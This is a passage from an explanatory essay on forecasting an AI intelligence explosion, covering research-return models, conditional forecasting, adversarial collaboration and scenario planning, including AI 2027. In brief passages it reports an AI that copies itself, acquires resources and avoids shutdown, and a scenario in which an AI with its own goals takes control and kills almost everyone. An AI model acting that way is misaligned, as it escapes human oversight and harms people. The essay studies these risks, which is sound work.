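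Listing separate paths has the opposite effect. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge the probability of a description, and that a more detailed description of the same event seems more likely because it brings more evidence to mind. In one of their studies, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes at 58%. Other students judged the parts separately and gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which adds up to 73%. (The true figure was above 90%, so the longer list happened to help.)

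An expert who gives 10% to an intelligence explosion might also give 8% to one driven by software, 5% to one driven by chip design and 4% to one driven by chip factories. The total of 17% is too high partly because several of these could happen together, and adding them counts the overlap more than once. Even without overlap, listing the causes separately would probably have raised her estimate. Listing the ways an explosion could fail to happen, such as a war, a treaty or a lack of new ideas, would lower it. An interviewer should therefore describe how an explosion could happen and how it could fail to happen in similar detail.

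People also fail to notice what a list leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. The full diagram had six named causes and a branch for "all other problems", which received 7.8%. For a second group, they removed three of the causes (the starting system, the ignition and vandalism). Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", which should have risen to 46.8%, but the second group gave it only 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake. AI experts may likewise fail to notice if a diagram of the routes to an intelligence explosion leaves out chip factories.

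Decomposition protects against the conjunction error, which is giving a combination of events a higher probability than one of the events alone. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The first group's average was 0.14% and the second group's was 0.47%, although adding the invasion could only make the outcome less likely. A detailed story can raise a forecast in the same way, but multiplying the probabilities of its steps can't give a result higher than the probability of the least likely step.

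### Each doubling faster than the last

The second step in the chain, returns to research effort, has the most detailed economic model. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (who also worked on the interviews about a 900-fold increase in labour) present it in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI can do all AI research and that the amount of hardware stays fixed, so progress can come only from better software.

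Their simplest example starts with one AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, AI becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two AIs need three months for the first of these and four AIs need four and a half months for the second. Progress fizzles because each doubling takes longer than the last. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half. If that pattern continues, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and any number of doublings would take less than eight months in total.

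In both cases, further improvements get harder to find. The outcome depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the AI workforce. Eth and Davidson measure this with a number r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. A doubling of software means any improvement worth as much to research as running twice as many copies of the AI. Each doubling then takes

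2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. At r = 1 this equals 1 and progress is steadily exponential. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes 30 days, the next three take about 41, 55 and 74 days. If r is 3, they take 19, 12 and 7.6.

An r below 1 does not guarantee slow progress, because the starting speed matters too. With r at 0.9 and a first doubling in three days, Eth and Davidson calculate that the first year would bring roughly five years' progress at today's rate, and the second year only one and a half. Anna would call that first year an explosion, but Ben would not, because his definition requires ten years' progress in one year.

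They estimate r from past research, when people did the work. This takes one measurement of how fast software improved and another of how fast research effort grew. The rest of the estimate is largely judgement:

| Input | Effect on r | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image-recognition software, 2012–2022 | 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4 | Measured efficiency, and a count of researchers who published in the field |
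| Computer chess, linear programming, reinforcement learning and logic-problem solvers | 0.8, 1.1, 1.6 and 3.5 | Similar measurements, but less relevant to today's AI |
| Improvements made after the main training run | Up to twice as high | Mostly judgement |
| New abilities, as opposed to cheaper versions of old ones | Perhaps twice as high again | Judgement |
| Best guess with hardware still growing | About 1 to 4 | Judgement |
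| Best guess with hardware fixed | About 0.5 to 2 | Judgement |

The measurements alone don't show whether r is above 1, since even the 90% range for image recognition includes values on both sides of 1. The corrections for new abilities and fixed hardware are each about a factor of two, which is more than the difference between 1.4 and 1. A reader who accepts every measurement but doubts the corrections could therefore put r above or below 1.

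Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI has automated AI research, hardware stays fixed and nobody steps in to prevent it. They hesitated to publish a figure because readers might anchor on it. Their range roughly covers the last three steps of the expert's chain, which multiply to 15%, so their estimate is two to four times hers. A more detailed follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, draws heavily on the same 2024 estimates of research returns, so it gives little independent support to the first paper.

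### Whether chips would hold the loop back

Researchers made the software gains in these data while their computing power was growing quickly, and that growth may have made many of the gains possible by allowing more and larger experiments. If so, the historical r is too high for a world in which the number of AI researchers rises sharply but the number of chips does not.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They could also learn from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But these workarounds may take time, and small experiments can mislead, as one of Davidson's interviewees warned.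 Eth and Davidson therefore lower their estimate of r for fixed hardware without concluding that an explosion is impossible.

There is little direct evidence on how well extra research labour can make up for scarce chips. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) describes wild disagreement among experts over whether such obstacles would block the loop. One study tried to measure this substitution from changes in the relative price of labour and computing power, but Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call its findings inconclusive. They would like AI companies to give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. Since that would be expensive, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the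 computing power, and with both doubled.

The three answers would indicate how a manager views the loop. Answers of 41%, 41% and 100% would match the formula Cotra used, in which extra labour always helps somewhat. Answers of 5%, 5% and 100% would mean that neither resource is much use without the other, so a huge AI workforce would mostly wait for chips. Managers can answer from experience without an opinion about an intelligence explosion, but the questions cover only a doubling, and automation might bring a far larger increase.

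Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the initial training of models have improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. Perhaps new algorithms help only when companies have more chips to run them on, in which case an explosion with fixed hardware would soon stall. Or perhaps researchers neglected algorithms for small models because they expected to have more chips the next year, and they would have good reason to look for such algorithms if hardware were fixed.

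Training takes time even when there are enough chips. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. At 75%, they fit into eight months. If the runs never get shorter, the loop can repeat only six times a year. The philosopher Toby Ord treats this time per loop as pivotal but neglected in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He argues that growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching such a date. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, so they would not count faster-than-exponential growth that never reaches infinity, however fast it looked to people living through it.

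### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent estimated

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to calculate how strong the loop was in September 2026, before METR published its estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. In their model, AI progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and chips, if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

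- **The return to research.** Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, and research inputs have also roughly tripled each year. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives 1.
- **The effect of better algorithms on AI capability.** On the scale they use, this is about 6.5. The scale is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.
- **The effect of AI capability on research.** They have almost no direct evidence for this quantity, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

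The answer is 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, so a model that scores one point higher on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is about 9% a point (the natural logarithm of 4, divided by 16). By this estimate, the loop had a little under 60% of the strength it needed.

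Naam thinks the loop is much further from the threshold. He calculated that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an explosion, whereas the figures of 15% and 9% imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. The fourfold gain is a likely reason for this gap. Cunningham and colleagues consider it very probably too high, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. If the true gain at Anthropic were 1.4 times, each point on the index would add about 2% to productivity, and the loop would have to be about seven times stronger. Naam may not have reasoned this way, but someone who doubts engineers' reports of their own productivity can get a figure like his from the same formula.

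Other estimates push the answer in the opposite direction. Cunningham and colleagues list one in which algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, once improvements after the initial training are included. The return to research would then be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, which a fourfold gain in productivity would already exceed. This assumes that research inputs only tripled. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so inputs may have grown faster, which would raise the threshold again.

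The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the benefit of each further point has probably been rising. The calculation is therefore weak evidence about whether the loop will soon sustain itself. It is more useful for identifying two numbers that an interviewer should ask an economist or AI researcher to estimate: how much AI raises research productivity, and how much faster algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. AI companies could narrow the range by disclosing what they spend on researchers, on experiments and on running AI for research. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on the last of these.

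The fourth step in the chain, that growth lasts, does not follow from passing the threshold. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only one of two equally expensive processes in training, it can cut the total cost by at most half. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, unless AI learned to improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. But their main calculation leaves out the revenue loop, in which better AI earns money that buys more chips. That loop, like chip design in the earlier example, could keep progress going after software alone had stalled.

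### Ranking questions by how much they would move a forecast

Economic models are of little use for questions about governments or accidents, which have no measured rate of return. The Forecasting Research Institute developed conditional trees to find out which future events would change experts' minds. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe them in *Conditional Trees* as simplified Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows from each event to those whose probability it affects. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of highly skilled generalist forecasters. Its "ultimate question" was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

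In interviews, experts proposed earlier events that would raise or lower their answer to the ultimate question. The researchers turned these into precise forecasting questions. For each one, forecasters estimated how likely the event was and how they would answer the ultimate question if it happened and if it didn't. The researchers could then rank the questions by how informative each answer would be.

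To see how such a ranking works, take a forecaster who gives the ultimate question 5% and is considering two possible events:

| | Chance that it happens | Her forecast if it happens | Her forecast if it doesn't | Expected improvement in Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event A | 20% | 15% | 2.5% | 0.0025 |
| Event B | 1% | 40% | 4.6% | 0.0012 |

To calculate the last column, she squares the change in her forecast for each outcome, weights it by the chance of that outcome, and adds the results. For event A this is 0.2 × (0.15 − 0.05)² + 0.8 × (0.025 − 0.05)² = 0.0025. Event A is about twice as useful to watch as event B, because although event B would change her forecast far more if it happened, it probably won't happen, and she would then learn almost nothing.

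To be consistent, her two conditional forecasts in the table, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must average to her present 5%. If they averaged to 8%, she would be expecting the evidence to raise her forecast, and she should raise it now.

McCaslin and colleagues compared questions from their conditional trees with popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the conditional-tree questions were on average about nine times as informative about extinction as the popular ones. Only eight superforecasters supplied the conditional forecasts for this comparison, and which questions are informative may differ between people who think extinction very unlikely and people who worry about it. The forecasting platform Metaculus has since asked its users the four most informative questions, along with the ultimate question.

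A shared list of questions can still miss the reasons for a disagreement. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* notes that people may divide the same problem into different parts. An economist might think in terms of returns and spending, while an engineer thinks about which research tasks AI can do. Each would find some of the other's questions irrelevant. The essay suggests that one person fill in the other's whole structure with her own probabilities. If the resulting forecast is far from her usual one, she has found either an inconsistency in her views or something the other person's structure omits.

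### Eight weeks of argument between two camps

The institute also applied this method to people who already disagreed. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would settle it. The project lasted eight weeks in April and May 2023 and followed up on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that it had 22 participants, 11 concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptical. The concerned participants were experts on AI or its risks, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Participants read background material, wrote out their reasons and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

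The two camps barely changed their views. The concerned participants put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that the disagreement can't be due to a lack of information or of contact with the other side, because the participants had plenty of both and still disagreed about as much. That seems right for these 22 people but is less clear for experts in general, because the institute chose participants for their opposing views, and people with firm opinions may be harder to persuade.

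The participants also looked for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, while years without one would make the concerned camp less worried. However, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) reports that the participants' forecasts implied the answer would close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of roughly twenty.

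The camps mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' strongest cruxes tended to be about alignment, meaning whether researchers can make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI. Theoretical arguments for the danger typically did not persuade the sceptics, but real demonstrations that confirmed those arguments would have. Debating the theory was therefore unlikely to bring the two camps together.

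The sceptics and the concerned camp agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both thought it very likely that powerful AI would exist by 2100. When the institute asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned camp 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would cause serious harm, and whether that harm would amount to an existential catastrophe. Takeoff speed could partly explain this, since a slow takeoff gives people more time to notice and fix problems. But these forecasts don't show how likely either camp thought an intelligence explosion was.

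### Forecasts for three speeds of AI progress

Conditional questions can also separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about its consequences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends asking how forecasts would change under different assumptions about investment, strategy or diplomacy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Ezra Karger and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast the American economy assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. Even for rapid progress, the economists typically forecast growth of only a few per cent a year.

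Experts can give the same overall forecast while disagreeing about its parts. Consider two economists who both expect average growth of 2.4% a year, and 2% if AI progress is not rapid. The first gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects it to bring 6% growth. The second gives it a 50% chance and expects only 2.8%. News that AI research was accelerating should change the first economist's growth forecast a great deal and the second's very little. The second would be more interested in evidence about how quickly companies adopt AI or what else limits production.

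Like Müller and Bostrom's questions, Karger and colleagues' scenarios specify how far AI advances but not how it gets there. To learn what economists expect from an intelligence explosion, an organiser would have to describe the feedback loop. For example, the organiser could ask them to assume that AI had done all the research at a leading company for a year and that each new model had arrived sooner than the last.

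## Scenario planning and tabletop exercises

Economists who have to assume a year of fully automated research must imagine for themselves what happens next, whereas scenario planners write it down. A scenario is a detailed, internally consistent account of one way the future could go, with no claim that it will. Planners usually write several to see how a decision would turn out in each. In a tabletop exercise, people play the governments and companies in a scenario, and their choices change how it goes. Neither method produces a probability of an intelligence explosion, but both make experts say what they think would happen next and who would do it.

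### Shell and the oil shock

Scenario planning owes its reputation to the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. In *Scenarios*, Pierre Wack (1985) describes how he and his fellow planners began with a trial in France that combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's control of the oil market. Each of the four resulting scenarios had an obvious strategy, but the strategies conflicted. The planners then wrote scenarios for the whole company, varying taxes, economic growth and competition from coal and nuclear power. Shell's top managers were used to gambling millions on drilling, but they could not see what to do with these scenarios.

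Wack concluded that planners must first work out what is already settled. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the water will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares in about a week. His team looked for the same kind of certainty in oil by comparing each producing country's reserves with the income it could usefully spend. Saudi Arabia could not spend what it would earn by pumping as much as the West wanted, so it would do better to leave the oil in the ground. A jump in prices was therefore nearly certain, and only its date and size were uncertain.

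To convince Shell's managers, the planners spelled out what business as usual would require. In one 1972 scenario, oil stayed plentiful only because of three miracles: explorers found vast new reserves in every region at once, producing countries willingly depleted theirs, and no war or accident ever interrupted the supply. Both sides of the argument about AI could use the same method to spell out what their views require. A sceptic could write a scenario in which AI takes over all the coding at a leading company and research still doesn't speed up, while a believer could write one in which automated researchers never have to wait for chips.

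Shell's planners expected the oil shock in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973. By Wack's own account, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios in the months after he presented them. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, blame this on how few top leaders had taken part. The episode is also a single success at one company, and firms whose scenarios missed the oil shock had little reason to publicise them. Harvard Business Review (2013) maintains that Shell-style scenario planning was never really about predicting the future. If so, the oil shock can't count as a successful prediction.

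### Four futures for one decision

The decision scientist Paul Schoemaker turned this practice into a series of steps in *Scenario Planning* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1995). A group starts with a decision and a time frame, then lists the trends and uncertainties that could affect the outcome. It builds a few contrasting stories around the most important uncertainties, tests its plans against each story, and names early signs that a story is coming true.

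Suppose a government must decide how to watch the leading AI companies over the next five years. It could wait for public benchmarks to show a jump, put inspectors inside the companies now, or draft an emergency law to restrict training and keep it in reserve.

Officials and outside experts list the forces at work, including chip supply, investors' money, returns to research, rivalry between countries and how much companies publish. Some of these are partly settled, because companies are already building the data centres that will open in the next year or two. Others are uncertain but wouldn't change which plan is best. The group keeps two forces that are both uncertain and important: how strong the research feedback is, and how visible progress is to outsiders. Crossing them gives four stories. (Wack later regretted that his 1972 scenarios had no proper names, so these have them.)

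In *Sprint*, feedback is strong and everyone can see it. Companies release a better model every few weeks, and voters demand action within months. In *Closed Doors*, feedback is just as strong, but one company keeps its best models for its own researchers while its public models improve at the usual pace, and officials relax.

In *Plateau*, feedback is weak and progress is easy to follow. AI writes nearly all the code, yet each new model takes as long to build as the one before. In *False Alarm*, feedback is weak and the companies are secretive. False rumours of a breakthrough spread, a rival country believes them, and governments nearly act on them.

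| Plan | Sprint (strong, visible) | Closed Doors (strong, hidden) | Plateau (weak, visible) | False Alarm (weak, hidden) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait for benchmarks to jump | Works, but leaves little time | Fails, because released models look ordinary | Works and costs almost nothing | Leaves officials with only rumours |
| Put inspectors in companies | Gives earlier notice | Gives the only warning | Mostly wastes money | Shows that the rumours are false |
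| Keep an emergency law in reserve | Ready when needed | Useless unless officials know when to invoke it | Stays unused | Could stop harmless research |

Inspectors help in three of the stories and do little harm in *Plateau*. The law is risky on its own, but less so if it takes effect only when inspectors report that research is accelerating. The group can reach this conclusion without agreeing on how likely strong feedback is. An expert who thinks inspectors would be useless must say where the table is wrong and why. For example, a company might be able to hide its best model from inspectors too.

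Early signs are useful only if they differ between scenarios. The release dates and scores of new models would distinguish *Sprint* from *Plateau*. But *Closed Doors* and *False Alarm* look alike from outside, since both have secretive companies, ordinary public models and rumours. Telling them apart requires finding out whether the time between new internal models is shrinking.

So far, the group has only crossed two fairly obvious uncertainties, as Wack's team did in France. Wack next studied what each party wants. An AI company that is short of chips has to divide them between serving customers and running automated researchers. If feedback is strong, the chips may be worth more in research, and the company may sell less and release fewer models just as its real progress speeds up. But it also needs customers' money to buy more chips. An expert who knows these companies' finances could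 say which pressure is greater.

### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Scenario planners disagree about whether to assign probabilities to their scenarios. EBSCO's *Scenario Planning* distinguishes an intuitive school, which includes Shell, from a formal one that gives each scenario a probability.

The intuitive school has two good arguments against assigning probabilities to scenarios. A story detailed enough to be useful has almost no chance of happening exactly as written. And once scenarios have probabilities, managers tend to plan for the likeliest one, which brings back the single forecast that Wack wanted to replace. But without any numbers, spending a fortune on a remote danger can look as sensible as spending it on a near certainty. Some guides compromise by choosing scenarios that are about equally likely. That rule would leave *Closed Doors* out of a set written by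 people who give it 1%, although they may need it most.

Part of the dispute goes away if experts assign probabilities to the four combinations of conditions instead of to the stories that illustrate them. Suppose an expert gives strong feedback a 30% chance. She thinks there is a 60% chance that companies would hide their progress if feedback were strong, and a 30% chance if it were weak. Her probabilities are then 18% for strong and hidden, 12% for strong and visible, 21% for weak and hidden, and 49% for weak and visible.

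If companies become secretive, only the two combinations with secrecy remain, and her probability of strong feedback rises to 18 / (18 + 21), or 46%. A colleague who also starts at 30% but thinks secrecy is equally likely whether or not feedback is strong would stay at 30%. They would react differently to the same news because they disagree about how companies behave.

### Why a vivid story seems likely

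Imagining an event can make it seem more probable. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than the others did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but their predictions of the team's record showed no such effect.

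Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the event they had imagined, but this added nothing to the effect of imagining it. He attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

Imagination can also influence behaviour. In 1982 Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter had some homeowners imagine enjoying cable television, while others only heard about its benefits. About 47% of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the second.

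The effect can also reverse when an event is hard to picture. When a team led by Steven Sherman asked students to imagine catching a disease, those given vague, hard-to-picture symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it. An intelligence explosion may be easy or hard to picture, depending on who describes it. If an interviewer asks an expert to imagine one and she can't, she may lower her probability even though she has found no reason to think it less likely.

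Adding detail to a scenario makes the event easier to picture and explains how it could happen. "An intelligence explosion begins in 2029" gives no cause. "In 2029 a chip shortage ends, a company puts its new chips to work on research, and an intelligence explosion begins" includes a cause and sounds more believable. But each added detail can only lower the probability, and readers who miss this make the conjunction error that Tversky and Kahneman found in professional forecasters. Each step may make sense on its own, but these readers don't multiply the probabilities of the steps together.

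The distortion gets worse when experts imagine several futures in turn. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes scenario exercises with specialists on countries such as Canada, where one question was whether Quebec would secede. After working through detailed versions of different outcomes, some experts gave probabilities that added up to more than 1, although only one outcome could happen. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas, usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, but they were more affected in these exercises because they found it easier to believe each new story.

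Suppose this happened to the expert in the previous example. After reading all four stories, she gives 30% to *Closed Doors*, 25% to *Sprint*, 30% to *False Alarm* and 55% to *Plateau*, a total of 140%. Dividing each figure by 1.4 brings the total back to 100%, but her probability of strong feedback has risen from 30% to 39%, even though she has only read the stories. An organiser should therefore collect probabilities both before and after the exercise, and ask for a reason for any change.

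Training can limit the damage. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. The scenario module took about 45 minutes and taught forecasters to consider more possible futures and avoid probabilities that add up to more than 1. Both kinds improved accuracy, but probability training, which covered base rates and averaging, helped more.

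Training improved forecasts modestly. Among people who forecast alone, Mellers and colleagues found average Brier scores in the first week of a question of 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training, on a scale where 2 is the worst result. Most of the questions closed within months and had past cases to learn from. An intelligence explosion has no past cases, so the advantage of learning to use base rates may not carry over.

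### Effects on confidence and plans

Scenario planners often say that their method reduces overconfidence. Schoemaker tested this on MBA students in a 1993 paper and found that they gave wider ranges for figures such as profit margins after using scenarios. He suggested that the method uses one bias to offset another. People find detailed stories too believable, so they take seriously some outcomes that overconfidence would have led them to ignore. But when he asked people to give reasons for extreme outcomes, their ranges could shrink, because they didn't believe their own reasons.

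In 1996, Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found the opposite of Schoemaker's main result. After reading scenarios, their undergraduates became more confident in fifty-year forecasts of things like world population and Chicago's murder rate. Unlike Schoemaker, Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, and their students knew less about what they were forecasting than his did.

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) tested working experts instead. Shippers, carriers and government planners judged possible investments in American roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. At a one-day workshop, small groups each studied one scenario, and in the afternoon everyone heard about all of them. At a seaport, 198 of 285 judgements changed between surveys taken before and after the workshop. But average confidence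 rose only from 81.1% to 81.4%, because increases and decreases cancelled out.

The results from the middle of the day, when each expert had studied only one scenario, are more worrying. When experts changed their minds about investments that looked useful in that scenario, 63% of the changes were favourable, compared with 47% for all investments. For investments that looked wasteful, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed only 37% of their judgements, while the average was 71%. Someone who has read only one vivid story about AI is in much the same position as these experts were then.

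Scenarios seemed to make experts at a federal agency want to keep their options open. The 27 experts chose how firmly to commit money to 13 kinds of infrastructure, before and after a day-long scenario exercise. The share of choices for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, and the share for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. There was no control group, so we can't tell how much of this change came from the scenarios and how much from a day's discussion. The statistical test also treated the 27 experts' 351 choices as independent, so the result is less certain than it looks.

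Other experiments had similar results but used students or games. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning made 252 graduate management students less prone to framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. It also raised the students' ratings of their own decisions more than traditional planning tools did. *Overcoming strategic persistence* reports that players of a business simulation who imagined several futures were more willing to drop a strategy that had stopped working. None of these studies measured whether scenarios help people anticipate an unprecedented event.

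In *The Limits of Forecasting Methods in Anticipating Rare Events* (2010), Paul Goodwin and George Wright looked for methods that could give well-calibrated forecasts of rare events with large effects. They found serious weaknesses in all the methods they considered, including Delphi and prediction markets. Comparable cases are lacking, and a whole group may see the problem in the same mistaken way, in which case averaging its members' views doesn't help.

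Scenario planning avoids the calibration problem because it makes no forecast, but its users can still leave out the event that matters. If everyone in the room assumes that AI companies will release their best models, nobody will write the *Closed Doors* scenario. Goodwin and Wright recommend appointing devil's advocates and having two groups build plans on opposite assumptions. They also advise organisations to protect themselves against harmful surprises while remaining able to benefit from good ones, so that they depend less on anticipating the event. Organisations can follow this advice without deciding whether an intelligence explosion is rare or likely, but it is harder to follow if the event could be too large for any organisation to protect itself.

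### The making of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a single detailed story with dates. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote it one period at a time, asking each time what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

The story was supported by separate forecasts of computing power, the date when AI would match the best human coders, the speed of progress after that, the goals AI systems might have, and security at AI companies. To estimate the speed, the team asked how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divided by how much AI would speed up the work. If people would need ten years and AI makes research 25 times as fast, the step takes about five months.

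The result depends heavily on that multiplier. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains that, in the scenario's forecast, more efficient use of chips makes up for a shortage. Ho and Whitfill found that experts disagree wildly on this point.

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the team also drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people, and the forecasting company FutureSearch made independent forecasts of timelines, takeoff and revenue. Hundreds of people reviewed the text. Those who agreed to be named include Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about current AI, and Toner, who co-wrote CSET's workshop report. The team sought criticism from these reviewers, who do not necessarily agree with the story.

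Some contributors also worked on other studies. Jurkovic, who helped interview five researchers about a 900-fold increase in labour, co-wrote the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*. Readers should therefore check whether the same people worked on an interview study and a scenario before counting them as separate evidence of fast progress.

The story splits in late 2027, when the leading company finds signs that its AI has goals of its own. In one ending, the company races on and the AI eventually takes control and kills almost everyone. In the other, it slows down, builds AI that people can supervise, and keeps control. The team wrote the second ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. Both endings follow the same fast run of automated research and differ in what people decide to do about it, so comparing them gives no evidence about whether research feedback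 would be strong.

### A date in the title

Many readers take *AI 2027* as a prediction, which is natural given the year in its title. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, calls it a hypothetical narrative and in the next sentence recommends its "bold predictions". A review in Inference Magazine, also titled *AI 2027*, says readers can treat the scenario as a step-by-step forecast or as speculative fiction meant to persuade, and recommends both readings.

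Kokotajlo responded to the criticism that it is "just sci-fi" in an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun. He said most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point. He recalled an earlier exercise in which people wrote stories about the future. Some invented a character and described a day in her life, while he and others started from the present and put dates on events. Dates make a story easier to check, but also easier to mistake for a firm prediction. A later section compares this one with what happened.

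In November 2025 the team added a note to the website saying that it did not know exactly when such AI would arrive. When *AI 2027* came out, the team thought 2027 was the most likely year, but its members' median dates were somewhat later. These beliefs are consistent. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 48% across later years and never. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, and she thinks it 80% likely that such AI won't arrive in 2027. The full story, with its particular thefts, votes and negotiations, is much less likely than such AI arriving in 2027.

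The team also offers $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing its mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. These offers could lead to corrections and more scenarios, but most readers will still see only the original.

Government planners usually publish several scenarios together, so anyone who reads the whole set is unlikely to mistake one for the official prediction. Britain's Government Office for Science wrote five for its *AI 2030 Scenarios*, including one in which AI falls short of expectations. They vary in how capable and safe AI is, who controls it, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate.

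The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also wrote five scenarios. They differ first in whether automated research drives rapid growth towards fully autonomous AI or progress levels off and AI remains narrower, which is close to the question in dispute here. The second variable is whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings. Unlike *AI 2027*, this set lets a reader compare a world where research feedback is strong with one where it is weak.

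Sets of scenarios also have a weakness. If planners publish stories in which AI races ahead, levels off and disappoints, almost any outcome will resemble one of them, so the outcome can't show that the planners were wrong. Critics of *AI 2027* have much more specific claims to dispute. A sensible way to combine the two approaches and draw out experts' reasoning would be to have each side write one dated story as detailed as *AI 2027*, then ask both sides to mark the first event at which they think the other's story goes wrong.

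### Acting out the story

A written scenario contains only what its writers thought of. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped run crisis games during the Cold War, observed that people cannot list the things that would never occur to them. In a tabletop exercise, other people supply some of the ideas the writers would have missed. Each player takes a role, such as the president of the United States or the head of an AI company. In each turn, which may represent several months, players negotiate and state their actions, sometimes in secret. An umpire then decides what happens, and the next turn begins from there.

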